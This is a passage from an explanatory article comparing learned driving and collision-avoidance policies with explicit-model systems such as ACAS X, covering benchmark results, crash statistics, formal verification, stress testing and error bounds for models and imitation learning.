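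NVIDIA says it combines the two approaches in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end system does the core driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. Learned networks therefore do most of the driving in all three companies' systems, but none of the companies has shown that its network would be safe enough alone.

### The planner that beat its learned rivals in 2023

To compare planners fairly, researchers need to give them the same traffic and information. The benchmark nuPlan does this with traffic scenes from real drives. It runs the scenes in closed loop, meaning the simulated car goes where the planner sends it. In an open-loop test, the car follows the recorded path whatever the planner proposes, so the planner's choices never affect the situations it faces next.

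Dauner and colleagues reported in 2023 that PDM-Closed, a planner with no learned parts, beat the learned planners on the nuPlan benchmark. It generates candidate paths using a standard formula for following the car ahead, scores each with a hand-written function and selects the best. The result surprised researchers, who had largely moved on to learning, but PDM-Closed had an advantage because its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own scoring rule.

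Later learned planners have caught up. The table shows the scores out of 100 that Look collected and the score of Look's own planner. "Replayed" traffic follows its recorded course, and "reactive" traffic responds to the simulated car.

| Planner | Type | Standard scenes, replayed | Standard scenes, reactive | Hard scenes, replayed | Hard scenes, reactive |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
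| PLUTO | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | Learned, with rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| Look's lattice planner | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

Diffusion Planner, which learned by copying recordings, scores highest on the standard scenes when a rule-based step refines its output. Without that step, it scores 10 points lower in reactive traffic. CaRL, which learned by practising in simulation, loses less than a point when traffic starts to react, while Diffusion Planner without refinement loses 7. This fits the idea that practice teaches a policy to interact in ways that copying recordings does not, although two planners are weak evidence for it.

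The hard scenes are an unfair test of PDM-Closed because they were chosen from scenes it handled badly. The lattice planner, which samples smooth paths at different speeds and offsets and takes the best-scoring one without a collision, does much better on them. Its weakness is that, like every planner in the table, it receives a detailed map and the true positions of all other road users, and no car on the road has those true positions.

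### Sixteen textbook planners with a learned planner's eyes

Look removed that advantage in a November 2026 study by keeping UniAD's perception frozen and replacing only its planner. The replacement planners took UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines as input, including any mistakes in them, and had no detailed map. Like UniAD's planner, they sent six waypoints to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

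Each of the sixteen replacements combined one of four ways to choose a path with one of four ways to choose the motion along it. The best-performing combination starts with hybrid A*, which searches for a path around stationary obstacles using only curves the car can steer. An optimiser then adjusts the car's controls over the next three seconds to minimise a written cost function. This function covers comfort, speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and leaving the road.

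These planners have written costs, but they are not full explicit-model systems like ACAS X because they check each plan against one forecast position per road user at each moment, with no probabilities, and a neural network supplies the forecasts. UniAD's planner is not purely learned, since a final step pushes its waypoints away from areas it predicts other vehicles will occupy. The study therefore compares a written decision step with a mostly learned one.

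The main test used HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and renders what the cameras would see wherever the car goes. Its 436 scenarios add cars that stand still, approach, cross or steer at the test car. A run ends at the first collision, and the score out of 100 combines the share of the route completed with a rating for safety and comfort.

On HUGSIM, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat UniAD's and seven did worse. The average of all sixteen was 33.5, so most of the advantage depends on choosing the right one. Someone choosing by results on nuPlan, or by closeness to human paths in an open-loop test, would have picked the lattice planner on a simple reference line, which gained only 2.8 points on HUGSIM. Still, the best result was probably not luck, because a second combination of path search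 and optimiser gained 9.0 points, with a standard error of 1.4, and Look had not tuned any of the planners on HUGSIM.

The advantage varied with the kind of car added to the scene:

| Added car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 | 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 | 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 | 8.0 |
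| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 | 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 | 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 | 3.0 |
| Steers at the test car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 | 2.8 |

In one scenario, a car stands still 20 metres ahead. UniAD detects the car, but its planner keeps driving and hits it after four seconds. The textbook planner treats the same detection as an obstacle and passes on the left. Over all 80 scenarios with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the textbook planner in 13.

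Both planners fail when another car steers at the test car. UniAD's forecasts do not anticipate the turn, so a planner that checks its path against them finds no collision to avoid. The textbook planner sometimes did worse because it drove more slowly, whereas with UniAD's planner the test car had already passed by the time the other car arrived.

The gains do not seem to come from slower driving, although the textbook planner had reached only 2.2 metres per second after one second, compared with 3.5 for UniAD. The gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed, and only 4.0 points where the textbook planner was much slower.

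UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie with perception or planning. Running the planners on the simulator's true positions would have distinguished these causes, but Look did not do that.

The study is strong evidence that UniAD's planner makes poor use of information UniAD already has, but much weaker evidence about learned planners in general. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, higher than every textbook planner. WA-JEPA has its own perception, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from better planning. The textbook planner still scored higher than WA-JEPA in the second-hardest group of scenarios, 34.8 to 30.6.

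HUGSIM also leaves out much of what makes city driving hard. It adds only cars, never pedestrians or cyclists, and does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. It cannot measure rare failures either. UniAD crashes in two thirds of HUGSIM's scenarios, whereas a driver on real roads may go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes. A planner that halved the crash rate in HUGSIM would not necessarily crash less often on real roads.

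Look's open-loop results show why tests in which a planner's choices don't affect what happens next are a poor substitute for tests in which they do. On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, the lattice planner's paths were on average 0.735 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.947 for UniAD's. On a different version of this measure, a small network that relies on the car's own motion beat the lattice planner, with 0.35 metres against 0.43. Such a network can score well because continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. The collision ranking also depended on the method, with the lattice planner colliding less often than UniAD's under a strict test and more often under a coarse one.

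### What the crash records show

Real roads produce the rare events that simulators lack. The most careful independent comparison is a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* summarises the study, which covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis in four cities. The taxis had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, as Smart Cities Dive reported, which is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

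The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the study covered only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, too few for a meaningful comparison. The study left out freeways because Waymo did not use them at the time.

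The details suggest that the taxis avoid causing crashes, rather than just having milder ones. *Rise of the machines* reports that they rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The second figure is some evidence against the worry that cautious automated cars cause crashes by braking unexpectedly.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) takes another approach, comparing the mix of crash types in driverless-vehicle reports to the US road safety regulator with the mix among human drivers. This method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share.

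Jang also found that empty taxis can distort comparisons of injuries. Just over half of the driverless crashes involved a taxi with no passengers, which has fewer people to injure. About 28 percent of the driverless crashes in the comparison caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of the human drivers' crashes. When the taxi had a passenger, the driverless figure was 44 percent. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

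Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Tesla reports that cars using FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. A human supervises FSD, so these figures measure the person and the network together. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and if they take over in heavy rain, the most dangerous miles count as manual. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

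Tesla's comparisons with the US average have further problems. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the average describes cars more than 12 years old, and concludes that the company's headline claims do not hold up under scrutiny. The mix of roads also affects the crash rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. If crashes were three times as frequent off highways, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by 7 percent with no change in the software.

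Tesla also runs robotaxis. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is probably too harsh, because operators must report even very small bumps to the regulator. In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, only 28 to 36 percent of reported crashes would clearly or possibly have merited a police report. The same share of Tesla's 14 crashes would be four or five, or roughly 5 to 6 per million miles. That is still above the human average in the IIHS study, but with so few crashes the true rate could easily be lower or higher.

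Even this rough calculation is impossible for Tesla's newest vehicle. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives eight crashes in the first two months of service, but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a rate.

Waymo's better record may not be due to its validation layer or to its use of a modular design instead of a single network, because its cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and they drive in areas that Waymo selected. The IIHS data end in 2024, a year before Waymo published the description of its current network, so they may cover older software with more hand-written parts. Both companies' cars also rely on learning for most of their driving. Their records can show whether a particular car is safer than human drivers on particular roads, but they don't include a comparison group of cars with the same sensors and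 routes that make driving decisions from an explicit model.

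## Can anyone check what the system will do?

Driverless taxis had to cover tens of millions of miles before their crash records showed much about their safety, and those records describe only what has already happened. Engineers, regulators and accident investigators want to check a system sooner and more closely. They call a system auditable if they can, but the word covers four abilities: reading the assumptions behind the system, reconstructing one of its decisions, proving that a property holds in every situation, and finding failures before they occur in service. A system may allow only some of these.

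### Reading the assumptions

The assumptions behind ACAS X are short enough to read. A pilot who thinks an average response time of five seconds is too optimistic can object to that number without knowing how to program.

The logic table that a computer produces from those assumptions is not readable in this way. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines a version stored in two parts, one with 698,819 grid points and the other with 38,053,125. The system combines the parts, which gives about 649 billion distinct situations.

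Looking up a single entry doesn't help much, because each entry is an expected cost, averaged over every future the model allows. With the penalties from Asmar and Kochenderfer's version, an entry of 0.0125 could mean one alert and a 1 percent risk of a near mid-air collision (0.0025 + 0.01), or five alerts and no risk (5 × 0.0025). To find out which, an engineer has to recalculate from the model with the collision penalty alone.

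An end-to-end driving network has no written model for an auditor to read. The auditor can inspect the recordings and the objective used in training, but these don't show what the network learned.

### Reconstructing one decision

An investigator who has the log of an ACAS X encounter, including the belief state and the online costs, can repeat the arithmetic and see the cost of every advisory that the system could have given. In the head-on encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated, the expected cost of a descent was 0.001 below that of no alert and 0.008 below that of a climb. The decision to alert was therefore much closer than the decision to descend rather than climb. The 0.001 gap was a tenth of the penalty for an alert, so a somewhat higher penalty might have prevented the alert. The investigator can test this by changing the penalty and recomputing the table.

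This is still a comparison of numbers, whereas a pilot would give a reason such as "the intruder was levelling off above you". The investigator can get closer to such a reason by varying the inputs to see which change would have reversed the advice.

Engineers can replay a driving network's recorded sensor data through the same software and should get the same path. But the output usually doesn't include scores for the paths the car did not take. Planners that assign probabilities to several paths provide some of this information, but after imitation training those probabilities mostly reflect how often human drivers would choose each path, and drivers' usual choices aren't always safe.

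Intermediate outputs can help locate a fault. In Look's experiments, UniAD detected a stationary car and then hit it, so the error was in the planner. It is harder to explain why the planner didn't avoid the car, because the cause is spread over the planner's weights.

### Proving that advice is safe

Jeannin, André Platzer and their colleagues, who worked with the ACAS X development team, determined when following a given advisory is certain to be safe. They then checked whether the ACAS X table gives safe advice wherever some is available. They didn't try to prove that ACAS X always prevents a near mid-air collision. No proof could show that, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to work.

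For example, an aircraft is flying level when its pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot responds at once and accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the advised speed in about three seconds. After that, its height above the starting altitude at time t is:

25t − 25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

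At 20 seconds it has climbed 461 feet. If an intruder in level flight first comes within 500 feet horizontally at that moment, it will pass safely underneath as long as it is less than 361 feet above the climbing aircraft's starting altitude. A pilot who climbs faster than advised increases the separation. The safe region for an advisory is the set of all intruder positions for which this kind of calculation rules out a near mid-air collision.

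Jeannin and colleagues wrote the safe regions as formulas that hold for any speed, acceleration and pilot delay. They described an encounter as a loop in which the system picks any advisory whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot complies, and both aircraft move. They then used KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to prove that the loop can't end in a near mid-air collision, however many times it repeats. The proof doesn't rely on the logic table, so engineers can use the same formulas on later versions of ACAS X.

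The team then compared the table with the safe regions, using one arithmetic check for each of the 649 billion situations. Silence counted as safe if some advisory issued a second later would still be safe. Assuming pilots take three seconds to respond, the team found 15.2 billion situations, or 2.3 percent, in which the table's advice was not provably safe although another advisory was. The team did not prove the table's advice safe in all of the other 97.7 percent, because they include situations where no advisory was safe.

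In one of the disagreements, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither changed course, they would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still well apart horizontally, and would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed each other. The table advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off, and the intruder descends into it about 20 seconds later. The team traced this mainly to poor estimates of the time left before the aircraft met, so the developers were improving those estimates.

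In another case, the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending, and the table gives no advisory. A near mid-air collision follows 24 seconds later, which an immediate descent would have prevented. The table probably gives no advisory because its calculation stops once two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

Many of the 15.2 billion disagreements are probably false alarms. The proof assumes that the pilot follows one advisory for the rest of the encounter, whereas ACAS X would often strengthen or reverse its advice in time. The percentages are also shares of grid points, most of which describe situations that aircraft rarely meet.

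On the other hand, the check leaves out several ways in which advice could be unsafe. It assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line without a collision avoidance system of its own. It ignores the online costs, and it covers only the grid points. Interpolation between two points can produce advice that is best at neither, as in this invented example:

| | Climb | Descend | Level off |
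|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost at the first grid point | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Cost at the second grid point | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Interpolated cost halfway between | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A check of the two grid points would cover climbing and descending, but the system would level off halfway between them.

Later work removed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proves that under certain starting conditions the pilot with the advisory always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because an intruder that could outmanoeuvre the other aircraft could chase it down. The proofs show that a safe manoeuvre exists, but checking whether the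 table recommends it again requires comparing the table with the proven result.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Simulation can include the parts of ACAS X that the proofs leave out, but near mid-air collisions are so rare that random simulations seldom produce one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to search for them. A search program controls the random events in the simulator. In the paper's tests, these were mainly the manoeuvres pilots make when they have no advisory to follow. The program receives a large reward if a near mid-air collision occurs, and otherwise receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft miss each other.

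The program also receives a penalty for every improbable manoeuvre, based on the logarithm of the manoeuvre's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reflects how likely the whole sequence of events is. The penalty steers the program towards failures that might actually happen, rather than collisions in which a pilot suddenly dives at another aircraft.

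The method uses reinforcement learning to test a policy rather than to produce one. It doesn't need access to the internals of the system it tests. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X prototypes as compiled software and controlled the simulator only through the seed of its random number generator.

The team searched 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100. These are not accident rates, because the team chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst plausible outcome. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

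Several of the two-aircraft failures happened when the aircraft passed through the same altitude after an advisory but before the pilot had responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the intruder. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. An aircraft in that position is supposed to stay level while the others go around it, but here all three stayed level and converged at the same altitude. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

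These stress tests used Run 13, the same version that Jeannin and colleagues compared with their safe regions. That comparison could not have found the coordination failure, because it did not cover coordination or a third aircraft. The stress tests were also limited. They simulated sensors without noise and pilots who always responded after exactly five seconds, or three for a change of advice. If a search finds no failures, some may still exist.

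Lee and colleagues also ran a later version of ACAS X and TCAS II side by side, looking for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS II did. Some of the ACAS X failures involved aircraft climbing or descending very fast, and in some of these TCAS II succeeded because it had alerted earlier. ACAS X spares pilots many alerts by waiting, but waiting can lead to failure in these rare encounters.

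The search treats the system as a black box, so it works as well on a learned policy as on a table, and other researchers have used it on automated cars. Simulation is harder for an end-to-end driving network than for ACAS X, because the test has to generate realistic camera images instead of only positions and speeds, and a failure may be due to a flaw in the images rather than in the network.

### The same policy as a table and as a network

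Most comparisons between explicit-model systems and learned policies involve different tasks, sensors and designers. Research on compressing the ACAS X logic table into a neural network comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same policy exists in both forms. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) explains that compression is useful because certified aircraft computers have little memory. It cites earlier work showing that a neural network could replace an ACAS X table using about a thousandth of the storage, with no loss of performance in simulation.

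The systems in the studies below are research prototypes inspired by early versions of ACAS X, and none is used on airliners. The main one, VerticalCAS, has a table that scores nine possible advisories in each of 36 million states. Julian and Kochenderfer trained networks to reproduce these scores. Small errors in a score matter only if they change which advisory has the best score, so the training penalised errors that pushed towards a different choice far more heavily than others.

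The networks took up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and their advice matched the table's 94.9 percent of the time. They were roughly 12,000 times smaller, but they handled only intruders in level flight, while the table covers 39 vertical speeds for the intruder. For the same range of speeds, the reduction is closer to 300 times.

At this size the networks have about 26,000 weights, far fewer numbers than the table has, but they are no easier to read. Each weight can affect advice in every situation, while a table entry affects advice only in situations close to its grid point. An engineer who corrects one mistake by adjusting weights may therefore cause another elsewhere.

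The networks allow a different kind of proof. A verification tool takes a range of inputs, such as all altitude differences between 200 and 210 feet, and calculates upper and lower bounds on each output. If the upper bound on the score for "climb" is below the lower bound for "descend", the network cannot advise a climb anywhere in that range. The proof covers every value in the range, whereas Jeannin and colleagues checked the ACAS X table only at its grid points.

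*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) used such a tool to look for bad advice. It counted an advisory as unsafe if even a strong change of advice one second later might not prevent a near mid-air collision, and a different advisory would have left a way to avoid one. It divided the critical situations into 42,032 small regions and found at least one unsafe input in 3,957 of them, or 9.4 percent.

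In about two thirds of these, the network gave no advisory. Some may have come from the table rather than the compression, because the original policy also tends to give no advisory when a collision is close. Others arose where the region for climbing meets the region for descending at a single point. To pass the test, the network would have had to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation can be expected to do. Julian and colleagues considered the requirement too strict and proposed leaving a small margin around such points.

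For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer asked instead whether an encounter that starts 40 seconds out can reach a near mid-air collision. They divided the possible situations into 653,600 cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks might give in each. They then used the limits on the aircraft's acceleration to calculate which cells could follow, and repeated this second by second. When the intruder flew level and the pilot responded immediately, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The proof still held if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not when it differed by 6.

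The proof failed when pilots took three seconds to respond. The networks could reverse their advice each time the late response carried the aircraft past the intruder's altitude, and could keep doing so until the two aircraft met. A rule against reversing more than once restored the guarantee.

The proof also required a narrower range of pilot accelerations than the policy was optimised for. The original model allows a pilot without an advisory to accelerate at up to 10.7 feet per second squared, while the proof allowed only 3. A policy that balances the risk of collision against the disruption caused by alerts is designed to leave some risk, so it will fail a test that forbids every possible collision if the test's assumptions are broad enough. This would apply to the table as well as the networks.

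*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reported worse results for a set of larger VerticalCAS networks. It checked whether the networks stayed within the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved. There is one network for each previous advisory, and of the eight tested with intruders in level flight, two were safe. The six unsafe networks each had between 5,259 and 49,428 separate unsafe regions. In one failure, the pilot has an advisory to climb, the network reverses it to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, even the two safe networks had failures.

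This is consistent with the 2019 proof, which covered smaller networks and only the situations that an encounter could reach under the proof's assumptions. Teuber and colleagues checked every situation from which a safe outcome was still possible, including some that the networks' own earlier advice might have prevented. They also report the clearest example of good average performance hiding unsafe behaviour. A network they had trained to steer an airship in gusty wind did very well in ordinary tests, but verification showed that unlikely gusts could make it fail over large parts of its operating range.

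*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) ran the same check on the table and the networks, which none of these studies did. It checked how probable a collision is rather than whether one is possible. Its model makes the pessimistic assumption that the pilot responds late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. Under that model, the paper proved that a VerticalCAS encounter starting 40 seconds out, with the networks in control, has a less than 6.05 percent probability of ending in a near mid-air collision, whatever the starting altitudes and vertical speeds. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 4.73 percent. The probabilities it calculated for the table were slightly lower.

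So the compression reduced safety only slightly under this model, and the network could still be checked. The more important limit is size. The calculation took about ten days for a network with four inputs, and Katz and colleagues expect the method to scale poorly to inputs such as images.

### Auditing a driving network

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified have 270 neurons and about 11,000 weights, whereas SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving planner, has 86 million weights and takes images from six cameras. Even with a much faster verification tool, somebody would still have to write down what to prove. "Give no advisory that leads within 100 feet" is easy to express in altitudes and speeds, but "Never drive at a pedestrian" is hard to express in pixels because no formula separates images that contain a pedestrian from those that do not.

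Auditors can instead change something in a scene and see whether the plan changes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with SparseDrive in *CADET* because they were concerned that a planner trained by imitation may pick up on things that merely accompany good driving. If drivers in the recordings often slowed down near a certain kind of building, the network might learn to brake for such buildings.

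SparseDrive keeps an internal list of the road users it has detected. Guo and colleagues deleted one road user at a time from this list, reran the planner and measured how far the planned path moved. Separately, they used each road user's position, speed and type to calculate whether it could physically affect the car. If deleting a road user moved the path a lot but that road user could not affect the car, this was evidence of a false association.

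The first test of the method used a simple artificial planner with planted faults, such as braking for mailboxes. Of the objects the audit flagged, 95 percent involved real faults, and it caught 89 percent of the faults. The next test audited SparseDrive on 81 moments from recorded drives, with about 50 detected road users in each. Deleting a relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6 percent on average, and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5 percent, a ratio of about 9.5.

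SparseDrive therefore responds mostly to relevant road users. But Guo and colleagues also picked out the most influential irrelevant road user in each scene, and these changed the plan by 4.8 percent on average, as much as a typical relevant one. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the largest of dozens of values against an average. Still, something beside the road with no physical bearing on the car can sometimes shift the plan as much as the car ahead.

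The usual scores would not have revealed this. When the team made the planner ignore the road users they had flagged, its average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that distance from a recorded path is the wrong measure, which fits Look's findings about such tests. Alternatively, some of the flagged road users may have mattered. A bus at a stop is outside the car's path and not moving, but a careful driver slows down because someone may step out from behind it. The audit's test of physical relevance would probably miss that risk.

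An audit of this kind is a partial substitute for reading the assumptions. It can show that a planner depends on something it should ignore, but only for the scenes and objects the auditors try, and only if the network has an internal list they can delete items from.

Some driving models also explain their actions in words, such as "slowing for the cyclist on the right", which a logic table cannot do. The explanation is another output of a trained network, and training on plausible explanations does not guarantee that it describes what made the car brake. Auditors can check it with the deletion test. If the car slows just as much after they remove the cyclist from the scene, the explanation was wrong.

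## What happens when the model is wrong or the data miss a case?

An audit may find a wrong number in a model or a false association in a network. The harm from either error depends partly on how far it spreads from one decision to the next.

### One wrong probability

In the two-moment alert example, the model used a probability of 0.1 that a conflict would persist to the second moment. Suppose traffic has become denser and the true probability is 0.2. The computed policy still waits, but waiting now has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, compared with 1.5 for alerting immediately. The collision risk rises from 0.002 to 0.004.

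The right choice changes at a probability of 1.5 / 11, or about 0.136, where the two costs are equal. If the true probability were 0.13, the model's estimate would be far off, but waiting would still be the better choice. If the true probability is above 0.136, the system makes the wrong choice in every encounter of this kind.

A policy that copied crews in the old traffic would also keep waiting. In either case, engineers could notice that more conflicts persist than before. With the explicit model, they could also change the probability that a conflict persists from 0.1 to 0.2 and see that the answer changes. With the copied policy, they would first have to find the penalties and the missing risks, which is most of the work of building the model.

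### How errors in a model add up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a model's predictions can be off over many steps. It uses rewards rather than costs, and a discount γ, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, rewards further away than a few hundred steps hardly count, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. For any fixed policy, the lemma says:

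error in predicted value ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · R / (1 − γ)²

In the first term, ε_R is the largest error in the reward for a single step. It can recur at every step, so it is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

In the second term, ε_P is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. In the alert example it is 0.1, because the model moves a tenth of the probability from "persists" to "resolved". The reward for each step ranges from 0 to R. Ending up in the wrong state can change all later rewards, which total up to R/(1 − γ). This error can recur at every step, so the term contains 1/(1 − γ) twice. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the squared term that errors in the transition model are more serious than errors in the rewards.

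The alert example has only one uncertain step, so the error is easy to calculate. The model predicts a cost of 1.1 for waiting, but the true cost is 2.2. The model is off by 1.1 because its probability is off by 0.1 and a conflict that persists costs 11 more than one that resolves.

Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the squared term overstates the possible error. The usual proof adds up the probability that the model misplaces at each step, so the total can exceed 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions of future states still overlap. If the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability per step, at least 99 percent of the remaining overlap is preserved at each step.

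In the worst case, a system stays in a good state forever and receives a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100. The faulty model gives it a 1 percent chance per step of dropping into a state with no reward, and so predicts a total of about 50. The error is therefore about 50, which is provably the largest possible for a model that is off by this much. The original lemma gives an upper bound of 99.

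A policy computed from the wrong model can do worse than the best policy by at most twice the largest error in predicted value. In the alert example, the loss is 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7.

Even the tighter limit is far too loose to certify a collision avoidance system. If a model misplaces 1 percent of the probability each second for 40 seconds, its predicted collision probability could be off by as much as 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 percentage points. Most of the collision probabilities that designers compare are well below 0.1 percent. Designers can use the lemma to identify which errors to worry about, but they can measure the effects of those errors only by testing.

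### How errors add up in a copied policy

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a similar result for a policy trained to copy an expert. The policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets. One mistake can take it into a situation that the recordings of the expert don't cover, and there it may err at every remaining step. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most εT, and its consequences can last up to T steps. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the policy's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by up to εT².

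For example, a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds. With ε = 0.001, the errors would add up to 0.1 if they had no after-effects, but the bound allows a total of up to 10.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The trained policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the developers add those answers to the data and retrain. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The loss then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that an expert could recover from any single mistake with limited additional loss. The drawback is that a partly trained policy has to act and make mistakes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with real airliners.

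Foster, Block and Misra qualified the older result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied plain imitation with a common training objective, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. They analyzed how close whole episodes come to the expert's as the number of recordings grows, rather than assuming an error rate per step. If a single policy of limited complexity is used at every step and can represent the expert, the loss need not grow with the square of T. If the total penalty for an episode is also capped, as when the only penalty is for a single collision, the loss need not grow with T.

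The two bounds look alike because in both cases the chance of having gone wrong builds up over time, and the consequences last for the rest of the episode. Later work showed that the squared growth in both bounds came partly from how people had measured the error.

The two errors measure different things, so the likeness doesn't show that the two methods are equally safe. In the lemma, ε_P covers every state and action, including those nobody has recorded, so data alone cannot establish it. The imitation error is an average over situations that experts meet, and developers can estimate it from recordings they kept out of training. But a small imitation error means only that the policy acts much like the expert, who may be unsafe.

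### Planning for a range of models

Designers who don't trust a single probability can give the computer a range. In a robust MDP, which Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui described in 2005, the transition model is a set U of possible models. The computer chooses the action whose worst case is least bad:

J(s) = min over a of max over T in U of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ]

Suppose the probability that a conflict persists is between 0.05 and 0.2. Waiting then has a worst-case expected penalty of 2.2, so the robust policy alerts at the first moment. If the true probability is 0.1, the expected penalty per encounter is 0.4 higher than necessary, because under the penalties the designers chose, the extra alerts outweigh the lower collision risk.

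The calculation is fast only if the worst case can be picked separately for each state and action. That allows for an intruder that would climb if we climbed and descend if we descended, which is more hostile than any real pilot. A designer can narrow the range, but with a range of 0.05 to 0.13 the policy would wait again, which would be wrong if the true value were 0.2. A range also can't make up for a variable missing from the model. For example, wider limits on vertical acceleration would not have prevented the ACAS X prototype's extra alerts beside parallel runways.

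### Pilots who do not do as they are told

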